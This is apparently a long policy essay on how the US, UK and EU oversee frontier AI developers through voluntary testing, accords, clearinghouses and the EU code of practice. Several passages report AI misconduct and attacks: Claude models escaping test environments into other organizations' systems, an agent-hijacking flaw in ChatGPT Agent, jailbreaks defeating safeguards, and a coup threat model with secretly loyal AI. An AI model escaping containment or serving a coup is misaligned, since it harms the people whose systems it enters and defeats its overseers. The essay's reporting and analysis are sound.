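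The same steps also keep information from everyone outside the meeting. A journalist gets no public notice that it took place. If she hears about it, she can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act. A former CISA official points out in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that exempting a meeting does not exempt its records. But the agency must withhold the developer's protected report, which is probably the document she needs. She can't find out whether the company had ignored a warning about those servers a year earlier, or whether the conversation moved from the intruder to a safety bill that everyone in the room disliked.

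The 2002 law protects a company's submission but not the facts in it, so a regulator that can obtain those facts independently may still use them. This is a useful safeguard at a nuclear plant, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has extensive powers to demand information. No federal regulator has comparable powers over frontier developers, so secrecy does more damage there. The government could reduce that damage by publishing who attended each meeting and what they discussed, and by releasing the technical findings once the companies have fixed the problem.

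In March 2025 the Trump administration abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, the legal framework that had let the sector councils meet officials in private since 2006. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) notes that replacing it took more than a year, while Chinese hackers sought lasting access to American infrastructure. The replacement, ANCHOR-CI, started on July 1, 2026, and is also exempt from the open-meetings law. It includes cross-sector councils, so CISA could set one up for AI without waiting for AI to be designated critical infrastructure. CISA's director can also add individual companies to existing sectors.

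The most important change may be who picks the members of the industry's councils. Companies used to choose their own representatives, which made it easy for established firms to keep out newcomers and critics. Now CISA's director can appoint and remove members. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management center, warns in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* that the agency needs a consistent process so that a seat does not depend on an administration's favor. The new rule reduces the industry's control over its councils, but it also lets officials punish a developer by removing it from a council, which would cut off its access to threat warnings. Publishing membership criteria and giving written reasons for any removal would help with both problems.

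### The AI board that lasted less than a year

The Department of Homeland Security had already tried to bring AI companies into this system. In April 2024 it created an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise the secretary on the use of AI in critical infrastructure. SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) lists its 22 members. Thirteen ran large companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Three were public officials, and the other six came from universities, think tanks, and civil rights and technology groups.

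The board could only give advice. Under the Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), it was exempt from the open-meetings law, and the secretary could remove its members at any time.

Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, complained in ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* that the board had almost nobody to represent open-source AI. Companies that sell access to closed models had a commercial reason to advise against open ones and could present this as concern for safety. Meta, then the best-known American developer of open-weight models, had no seat. Thacker's worry was reasonable, but it showed only that members had an opportunity for capture. Because the board met in private, it was hard to check whether they had used it.

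The board's framework separated attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI's design or use. It suggested voluntary responsibilities for cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The distinctions are useful, but voluntary responsibilities were about the lightest burden the companies could have hoped for.

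On January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. It then abolished the AI board itself, effective March 7, in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). In a letter on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's website (2025), one senator accepted that every president is entitled to choose advisers, but called it shortsighted to dismiss the existing ones without replacements ready. A former member of two of the department's committees predicted in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the new members would tell Trump what he wanted to hear.

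The dismissals also removed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks. In 2024 the board had blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft for a break-in by Chinese hackers, according to The Hacker News' *DHS Advisory Committee Memberships* (2025). Losing this board was probably the greater loss, because chief executives who lost their seats could still call the White House, and several of their companies joined the September 2026 accord. A body that had investigated a powerful supplier and published its findings is much harder to replace.

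### A clearinghouse for software flaws

Models that are good at finding software flaws can produce far more reports than programmers can deal with, and several teams may waste time on the same flaw. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order that Trump signed in June 2026, therefore gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, AI companies and infrastructure operators.

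The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, began work in July. Someone who uses AI to find a software flaw sends in a report, and the system checks it and removes duplicates. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, valid reports go to VINCE, an existing platform that CISA uses to contact software makers and coordinate disclosure. The maker then writes a patch and operators install it, but Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. The scheme supplements existing channels, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

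The White House (2026) promised coordination at a speed and scale never seen before. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who considered such promises overblown but thought the clearinghouse could help organizations decide what to patch first. This seems right, because installing patches is often the slow part. Even with a better list of priorities from the government, a small water company with one computer technician would still have only that person to install them.

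The Gold Eagle announcement named no participating companies, though SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Anthropic was likely to join. According to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the government also had not explained how it would choose which software to test, how long participants could keep a flaw secret, or whether everyone exposed to a flaw would be told about it. A software maker may want to delay disclosure for a long time to protect its reputation. The NSA could want the same, because it spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones and can exploit unpatched flaws. Publishing the number and ages of unpatched flaws would reveal a good deal about these delays without helping attackers.

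When Gold Eagle started, the main law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats was due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

The June order also gives some organizations privileged access to new models. CISA must help rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and others obtain cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Developers that join the order's voluntary testing scheme work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that get a model before everyone else. A bank that receives a powerful hacking model two weeks early can find and repair its weak points before criminals get it.

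That is a good reason for early access, but it also makes a place on the list valuable. A big bank gains an advantage over a smaller one, and a security company can build a product while its rivals wait. The order has no criteria for choosing partners and gives rejected companies no right they could enforce in court. The export-control order that kept Anthropic's newest models off the market that same month, before trusted partners got access, showed how much official permission can be worth. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* warns that voluntary arrangements like these may affect competition and become a standard of care, the level of caution courts expect in negligence cases. Developers would then have to follow a standard that no legislature had voted on.

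### How close should the companies and the state become?

Proposals for AI range from better information-sharing to a government project that absorbs the leading companies.

**An information-sharing body** is the mildest change. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a lead agency and a forum where developers exchange warnings, though it also asks Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security standards. Companies might use the forum to agree on what to tell regulators, and officials might exclude a company they disliked.

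**Utility-style regulation** would treat the largest AI companies somewhat like railroads or electricity suppliers. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for this in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. The government could separate cloud computing businesses from model developers and require companies to serve all customers on equal terms. They also favor public computing resources. Stigler studied this kind of regulation, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new trunk airline for decades, shows how it can go wrong. A duty to serve everyone could also prevent a developer from refusing to serve a dangerous customer or a government agency that wanted to use its model for mass surveillance.

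**Supervision modeled on bank stability rules** would look for risks that build up across the industry. Regulators learned from the 2008 financial crisis that banks that look safe individually can fail together. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) applies this idea to models that developers use internally. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to working groups independent of the company concerned. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot and later become law.

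Mehta would impose stricter safeguards on models that could do more damage, and estimates the potential damage as

ECAR = C × A × R

where ECAR stands for effective compute-at-risk, C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach. A and R run from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of computing power, autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.2 scores 10. If the developer connects it to many more internal systems and its reach rises to 0.8, it scores 40 and needs tighter controls, such as isolation from other networks or an independent audit. Mehta also counts the hours that experts have spent trying to break the model, giving full weight to testers who can inspect its internals and a fifth of that to those who can only send it questions. With equally independent testers, 300 hours of the first kind would count for more than 1,000 of the second. Mehta calls these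 weights placeholders. The largest developers would face extra requirements as "systemically important" institutions, like the biggest banks.

The formula measures autonomy and reach against the most autonomous and most widely deployed models so far, so if every developer's models become twice as autonomous, the scores don't rise. This is a problem because the system is meant to detect a build-up across the whole industry. Mehta would also track dangerous-capability tests and benchmark results, which might reveal such a build-up. The developers would supply much of the data, and could influence the scores by choosing what to measure. Officials would still decide how strict the safeguards should be, so they could be harder on a company for political reasons. Published formulas would at least make both kinds of abuse easier to detect.

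**Licensing** would require developers to get permission first. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to revoke those licenses. OpenAI would easily have qualified, so its chief executive was proposing a barrier to its rivals, though the barrier might also have prevented a dangerous release. An official who can refuse a license can also hold up a company that has criticized the government. The June 2026 order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

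**A public–private consortium** would let governments and companies share the work and the control. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose learning from Intelsat, an international organization founded in 1964 to run a global communications satellite network. Members paid for the network and had votes in proportion to their investment. The American member, Comsat, was a private company created by Congress, and it held more than half of the votes at first. A similar body for AI could let a company pursue its commercial interests with a government's authority behind it. It could also let the largest country decide which allies get the technology.

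**Government shareholding** already exists elsewhere in the industry. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, partly in exchange for grants it had already promised. Senator Bernie Sanders supported the deal because he thought taxpayers should share in the profits of companies they subsidize. A similar stake in a $1 trillion AI developer would be worth $100 billion. If a safety agency withdrew the company's best model and the shares fell by 20%, the government would lose $20 billion, so it would have a strong reason to leave the model on sale. Ownership also invites interference. Trump had publicly demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive two weeks before the deal, although the government agreed to take no seat on the board.

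**Nationalization or a single national project** would go furthest. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted and defended such a project in *Situational Awareness* the same year. He expected the leading companies to work for the government much as defense contractors do, so the government might not have to buy them.

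A merged project would probably depend on the companies' engineers and managers, who would then advise the officials meant to supervise them. The United States has combined promotion and oversight before, in the Atomic Energy Commission, which did both for civilian nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought it had neglected safety.

The more serious objection is that nobody might be able to stop the people in charge. Leaders who abuse power have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to carry out their orders, and some refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could replace these people, and that a small group might secretly make the systems loyal to itself. Rival developers provide some protection, since another company's models could help expose or resist a coup. A single secret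 project would remove those rivals and most of the outsiders who might notice a plot.

Aschenbrenner replies that leaving the technology to private companies would be worse, because they cannot protect their models from a determined foreign intelligence service. If China stole the models, he argues, the United States would lose its lead and perhaps the time it needed to make the technology safe. He also thinks such power is safer with a democratic government, which has courts, elections and a military chain of command, than with a company under one chief executive.

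The point about theft is strong, but governments can guard data centers, vet staff and share intelligence without merging the companies. The argument from democratic control is weaker, because a national project would keep much of its work secret, and courts and voters can only check what they know about. A government would not necessarily be more careful, either. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the military that moving too slowly on AI was riskier than "imperfect alignment," as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out.

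## Can voluntary testing agreements hold developers to account?

In pre-release testing, a government or outside body examines a model before the public can use it. The American and British governments do this mostly under agreements that developers are free to refuse. Such an agreement can hold a developer to account only if someone outside the company learns when a model does badly and can make the company respond. American officials have carried out dozens of tests under these agreements, but the public knows little about what they found.

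### What happens in a CAISI test

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements to reflect its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers. An announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, cites directives from the commerce secretary as a reason for the renegotiation but does not give the new terms.

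A test starts when a developer gives CAISI access to a model, often with its safeguards weakened or removed. Suppose a model with its safeguards in place refuses 90 of 100 hacking tasks and completes five. Testers learn that the safeguards stop most simple requests. If the same model completes 60 tasks without its safeguards, they also learn what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or what a user could do after getting around the refusals. Testers need both versions because a developer can improve the first result without making the underlying model less capable.

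Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems. The developer decides what to do about the findings, and NIST describes the outcome as "voluntary product improvements."

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent could, about half the time, take control of the computer it was using. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is a success for voluntary testing, but OpenAI had good reason to cooperate, since the repair was quick and the flaws endangered its own customers.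 A harder test would be CAISI advising a company to delay its best model by three months, and outsiders don't know whether CAISI has ever given such advice.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements, including some of unreleased models. Developers do hand over their models, but NIST's figure seems to include tests of models already on sale. NIST also does not disclose how many evaluations found a serious problem or led a developer to change anything.

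### What the June 2026 order added

The executive order of June 2, 2026, which replaced the draft that Trump had refused to sign in May, directed the NSA and its partners to develop classified benchmarks to measure how well models can hack. The NSA's director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." This decision depends on hacking ability alone, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at helping someone design a pathogen would not be covered. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements, but the order gives its parent agency only a consulting role in the new scheme.

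A developer can offer the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The public may have to wait several more weeks while the partners fix their systems, so the whole process can take more than 30 days.

The order does not authorize mandatory licensing, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) observes that it built significant institutions for reviewing models before release, and Congress could later make the reviews compulsory without having to design them. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) tells developers that taking part may bring credibility and access to trusted customers, and advises them to check first how officials may use what they learn. Developers have another reason to take part. The government used export controls that same month to block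 Anthropic's newest models, so a company may reasonably wonder how voluntary the government's requests are.

### The framework that outsiders cannot read

The order gave officials 60 days to write a framework for these reviews, and they finished on time. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them in August. This is mild evidence that the companies did not write it, although the White House says it discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic.

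The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents. No public version seems to have appeared since.

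Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's letter of October 30. Officials found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. They did have to describe what they were withholding:

- One record is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated July 31.
- Another is a draft executive order from May 24, which the government cited as its record of the legal authority for the scheme.
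- The other 28 are messages, nearly all of them emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before its release. They run from June 25 to September 17.

These descriptions show that officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework. Officials also said they withheld the messages because the names came from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose partners and officials approve them. A bank that wants early access to a powerful hacking model may therefore need to be both a customer of the developer and acceptable to the administration.

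There is a good case for some secrecy. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the reviews are mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private. On this view, nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so officials have no meaningful verdict to hide. Publishing the test questions would also help developers train models to score just below the threshold.

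That argument applies to the questions and the results, but not to the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing partners. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* makes this distinction and warns that outsiders will suspect cronyism whether the government clears a model or objects to one. The government's explanations are hard to reconcile. In TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson defends withholding even unclassified material. Two months later, the government claimed that national security justified withholding the framework and that it could not separate out any passage for release.

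Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials previewed the framework for big companies but largely left out open-source developers. A developer that hasn't seen the framework can't tell what it would be agreeing to. The harm may be limited for now, because officials reportedly plan to review only the top American models, but a startup about to build one would want to read the rules first. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump on September 9 to publish them.

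*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written on behalf of Protect Democracy, makes the stronger charge that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. That claim goes beyond the evidence. The order gives officials no power to refuse a release, and nobody has shown that they have used the framework to do so, though anyone who suspected it would have no way to check.

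### Four layers of control and no penalty

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Zuckerberg reportedly drafted, relies on the six companies that signed it in September to check themselves. Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. All of these happened during testing, so a government review shortly before release could have come too late. The accord at least applies to training as well as to public use.

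The accord has four layers. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which contains no dates. CNA (2026) reported that the companies agreed on some dates at a meeting with officials on December 3.

| Layer | What the companies promised in December | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on hacking, biological and chemical risks | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 | Whether all six will use the same standards |
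| A team to check that the controls work | Form it by December 31 | Whether it can stop a release |
| An external auditor | Hire one by December 31 | Who qualifies, which method to use, when to finish and what to publish |
| An independent committee of the board | "Aim" to meet by January 31 | What it must do about a bad report |

The order of these dates is a problem. The companies will hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing the standards it will apply. The board committee also aims to review compliance by the day the standards take effect. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the committee may have only the company's own account of its compliance at its first meeting.

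National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord names no agency to supervise the companies and imposes no penalty. The accord also sets no qualifications for auditors and no common method of testing, and it doesn't require companies to publish the audits. Two companies could therefore hire auditors who run entirely different tests and both announce that they had passed, and a customer would learn almost nothing from comparing the two.

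The accord's wording is also weak. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" have the four layers. The official says any government lawyer would strike both words from such an agreement because nobody could prove a breach. This is slightly harsh, since the accord also declares that each company is committed to the controls and audits. But the companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and establish standards together, which also gives them an opportunity to keep those standards easy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and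 plaintiffs have already sued the companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of AI development.

The accord may be easier to enforce than it looks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that it could punish a developer for breaking a public promise. It would be much easier to prove that a company hadn't hired an auditor by December 31 than that its controls weren't "robust." The December deadlines therefore help with enforcement, but not with the harder question of whether the auditor did a good job.

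The commission may also lack the political will to act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that agreed on the dates with the companies. He is the official best placed to punish a company that breaks its word, but doing so would embarrass a project he helps lead.

### The task force in charge

Trump announced the task force on October 4 and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the task force's leaders report to the president and the White House chief of staff. Its report on AI's risks is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter under which the task force would consider whether the law should require developers to tell the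 government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a requirement would go well beyond the accord.

Some people involved in the task force have ties to the industry. David Sacks, who helped persuade Trump to drop the May order, is an outside participant. Scott Kupor, a vice chair, spent years at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders help fund Leading the Future. These connections don't prove capture, and Kupor has been tougher in public than they might suggest. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he says the government is not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work. He wants officials to be able to verify compliance after auditors have reported to the boards. So far this is only an idea he raised in an interview, and critics in Congress such as Representative Lori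 Trahan object that the task force has no legislation behind it.

### How the 2023 promises turned out

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration, and nine more joined later. They promised, for example, to test models inside and outside the company before release and to protect unreleased model weights from theft.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

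A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights very well and kept quiet about it, since a detailed description would help a thief. Some signatories weren't frontier developers, so a few of the commitments fitted them poorly and probably lowered the average. But the low scores show that outsiders could confirm little, even about two years after the companies made their promises. The 2026 accord is less detailed than the 2023 commitments, so anyone who repeats the exercise for the accord will have less to score.

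### How Britain tests models

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the closest comparison. Its technical staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and helping with biological weapons, and try to break the models' safeguards. Like CAISI, it is not a regulator and cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

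Companies did not always cooperate at first. They had backed pre-release testing at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but Politico reported the following April that OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models without giving the British institute access. Access improved later that year. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both.

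The British institute publishes much more than CAISI does about the models of leading Western developers. It also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests, so a university researcher can repeat some of its work or check its methods for mistakes. Outsiders can't do that with the NSA's classified benchmarks. But the institute decides what to release, and it withholds details that could help an attacker.

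Publication can also come too late to influence a launch. The joint report on Claude appeared about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Customers could still use the report to decide how far to trust the product, but outsiders could not have used it to argue for a delay.

### Can an evaluator criticize a company it depends on?

An evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its models has a reason to soften its criticism. Suppose the evaluator expects to test ten more models from a developer, and a harsh public report would raise the chance that the developer stops cooperating by 20 percentage points. By publishing, the evaluator would lose two future tests on average. An official who cares only about safety might decide that those tests are worth more than the report. The developer would not need to make a threat or hold an improper meeting that a journalist could discover.

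Published test results show some signs of this caution. In May 2024 the British institute reported that simple tricks could defeat the safeguards of all five models it had examined, but it identified the models only by colors, so customers couldn't tell which companies had made them. CAISI was much blunter about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. In 2025 it reported that a common trick made DeepSeek's most secure model comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

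The contrast fits the theory that evaluators speak more freely when they don't need permission, but doesn't prove it. The American models may have been much safer, and the administration had told CAISI to study Chinese models for reasons of its own. The joint report on Claude is also evidence against the theory. It named Anthropic's model and found that publicly known tricks defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, yet Anthropic went on working with both institutes. Developers may tolerate more criticism than officials fear, partly because a company that withdrew after a bad report would look as if it had something to hide.

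Governments can also depend on developers in other ways. In 2025 Britain signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore the use of their models in public services. A minister who had announced such a deal might not welcome a report that the company's safeguards were poor. CAISI has a similar problem because the commerce secretary has made it the industry's main point of contact in government and expects it to find flaws in the industry's products. A tester with a guaranteed budget, a fixed term for its director and a legal right to publish would be in a stronger position, even if access remained voluntary.

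### Speed, access and candor

Supporters of voluntary arrangements argue that they are fast, and the record mostly supports this. Officials wrote the June framework in 60 days, while the EU's duties for high-risk AI have still not taken effect more than two years after its AI Act became law. But governments can also undo voluntary arrangements quickly, as the renegotiated CAISI agreements show. Nothing forces a company to act when it is in no hurry, which is why the accord still has no date for a finished audit.

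The argument about access is also strong, up to a point. Developers have given officials unreleased models with the safeguards removed, which is about the most sensitive product they have. But they choose whether to take part, so coverage is patchy, and the developer whose model most needs a test may be the most likely to refuse it. Meta signed the accord but wasn't among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May, while Microsoft had a CAISI agreement but didn't sign the accord. Coverage was also patchy for the Paris call for AI safety and security in November 2026, in which ten companies agreed to allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI signed but Google and Meta did not, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the agreement.

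Candor is the hardest benefit to assess. Ball's argument that companies will tell officials more if they don't fear punishment is plausible, and OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent is consistent with it. But as long as the tests stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether companies are disclosing their worst problems or only the ones they have already fixed. Once a model is on sale, CAISI could publish some details of its testing without helping hackers: the model's name, the test dates, the kind of access CAISI had and whether the developer acted on its advice.

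People can report problems candidly even under binding rules. American pilots need a license, and the aviation regulator can ground them, but they can also report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

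## Can companies help write a code of practice without controlling it?

The European Union has tried to combine the expertise of a voluntary arrangement with a binding law. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of work, in Europe. The duties are broad. For example, the developer of a very advanced model must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but the Act doesn't specify which tests to run. A code of practice supplies such details, and the companies it applies to helped write it.

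### How the code works

The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to every developer of general-purpose models. Its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Under that chapter, a developer writes down its rules for managing risk, identifies the systemic risks a new model could pose, tests for them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then sends the EU AI Office a report explaining that decision.

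Companies can choose whether to sign the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that follows the code can use it to show that it is meeting its legal duties, with less paperwork and more certainty than by other methods. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties under the Act but must prove compliance some other way. The Commission has said it will check such companies more strictly, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, and signatories can expect smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

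This makes the code much stronger than the White House accord, which is not backed by law. It also gives companies a reason to influence the wording, because softening a sentence may change what the regulator accepts as obeying the law.

### Two kinds of access

Thirteen independent experts, mostly from universities and research institutes, wrote the text. They produced three drafts before the final version, which came out on July 10, 2025, about two months late. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed.

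Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, describes a less equal process. Over 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organizations. Roughly 30 model developers, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, could also attend separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Fifteen of these developers were American.

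The other 350 or so organizations mostly took part in large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on one another's questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. The AI Office had promised to circulate minutes of the company workshops, but insiders said it didn't. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one participant said the organizers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

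Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Those stakeholders did far outnumber developers, but a company with a large policy team and direct access to the drafters can have more influence than dozens of charities that each have one person reading the drafts. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some civil society groups praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and technical difficulty a barrier.

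The consultants who helped run the process also had ties to the industry. Wavestone, one of three firms the Commission hired, won a Microsoft partner award while it was supporting the AI Office. Another, the think tank CEPS, had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that campaigners planned to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants organized meetings and summarized written comments. This gave them less power than drafting the text would have, but summarizing hundreds of comments can affect which ones the drafters notice.

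There is a reasonable case for separate workshops. The AI Act lets the AI Office invite all model developers to help draw up the code, and gives civil society only a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could therefore be seen as a compromise. Drafters also need to ask engineers whether a test is feasible. But commercial secrecy is a weak reason for withholding the minutes, because competing companies attended the same workshops.

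The AI Office did not answer the investigators' questions before they published, and the drafters do not seem to have replied publicly in detail to the charge of privileged access.

### What changed between the drafts

The biggest dispute was over which risks companies had to look for. The second draft separated systemic risks, which every signatory with a very advanced model had to assess, from additional risks, which signatories could choose to consider. Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the compulsory list. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue for making it optional, and it became optional in the third draft.

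The third draft also weakened the copyright chapter. Companies no longer had to do "due diligence" on the copyright status of datasets they got from others, only to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. The draft also weakened their commitments to publish how they comply when authors refuse to let AI companies use their work.

Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, and other members who had negotiated it wrote to the Commission in March 2025 to express "grave concern" (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025). They objected that assessing various systemic risks had "suddenly become entirely voluntary" (De La Feld, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*, 2025). Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest at the industry's influence.

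The companies thought the code was still too burdensome. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach," and Google and Microsoft argued that its copyright rules would make them prove their innocence. An industry blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, complained that even the third draft went beyond the Act. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports that the US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

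The final version gave each side some of what it wanted. It names four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, but companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The final version also dropped the separate measure on datasets obtained from others.

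Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, criticized that draft for leaving the role of external evaluations unclear. The final code keeps outside assessment, requiring companies to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. A company is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could become a large loophole if developers decide who counts as qualified.

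Companies have to disclose less to the public. The AI Office gets the full safety report, but a company has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out commercially sensitive details. Outside researchers will therefore often be unable to check whether the company's reasoning was sound.

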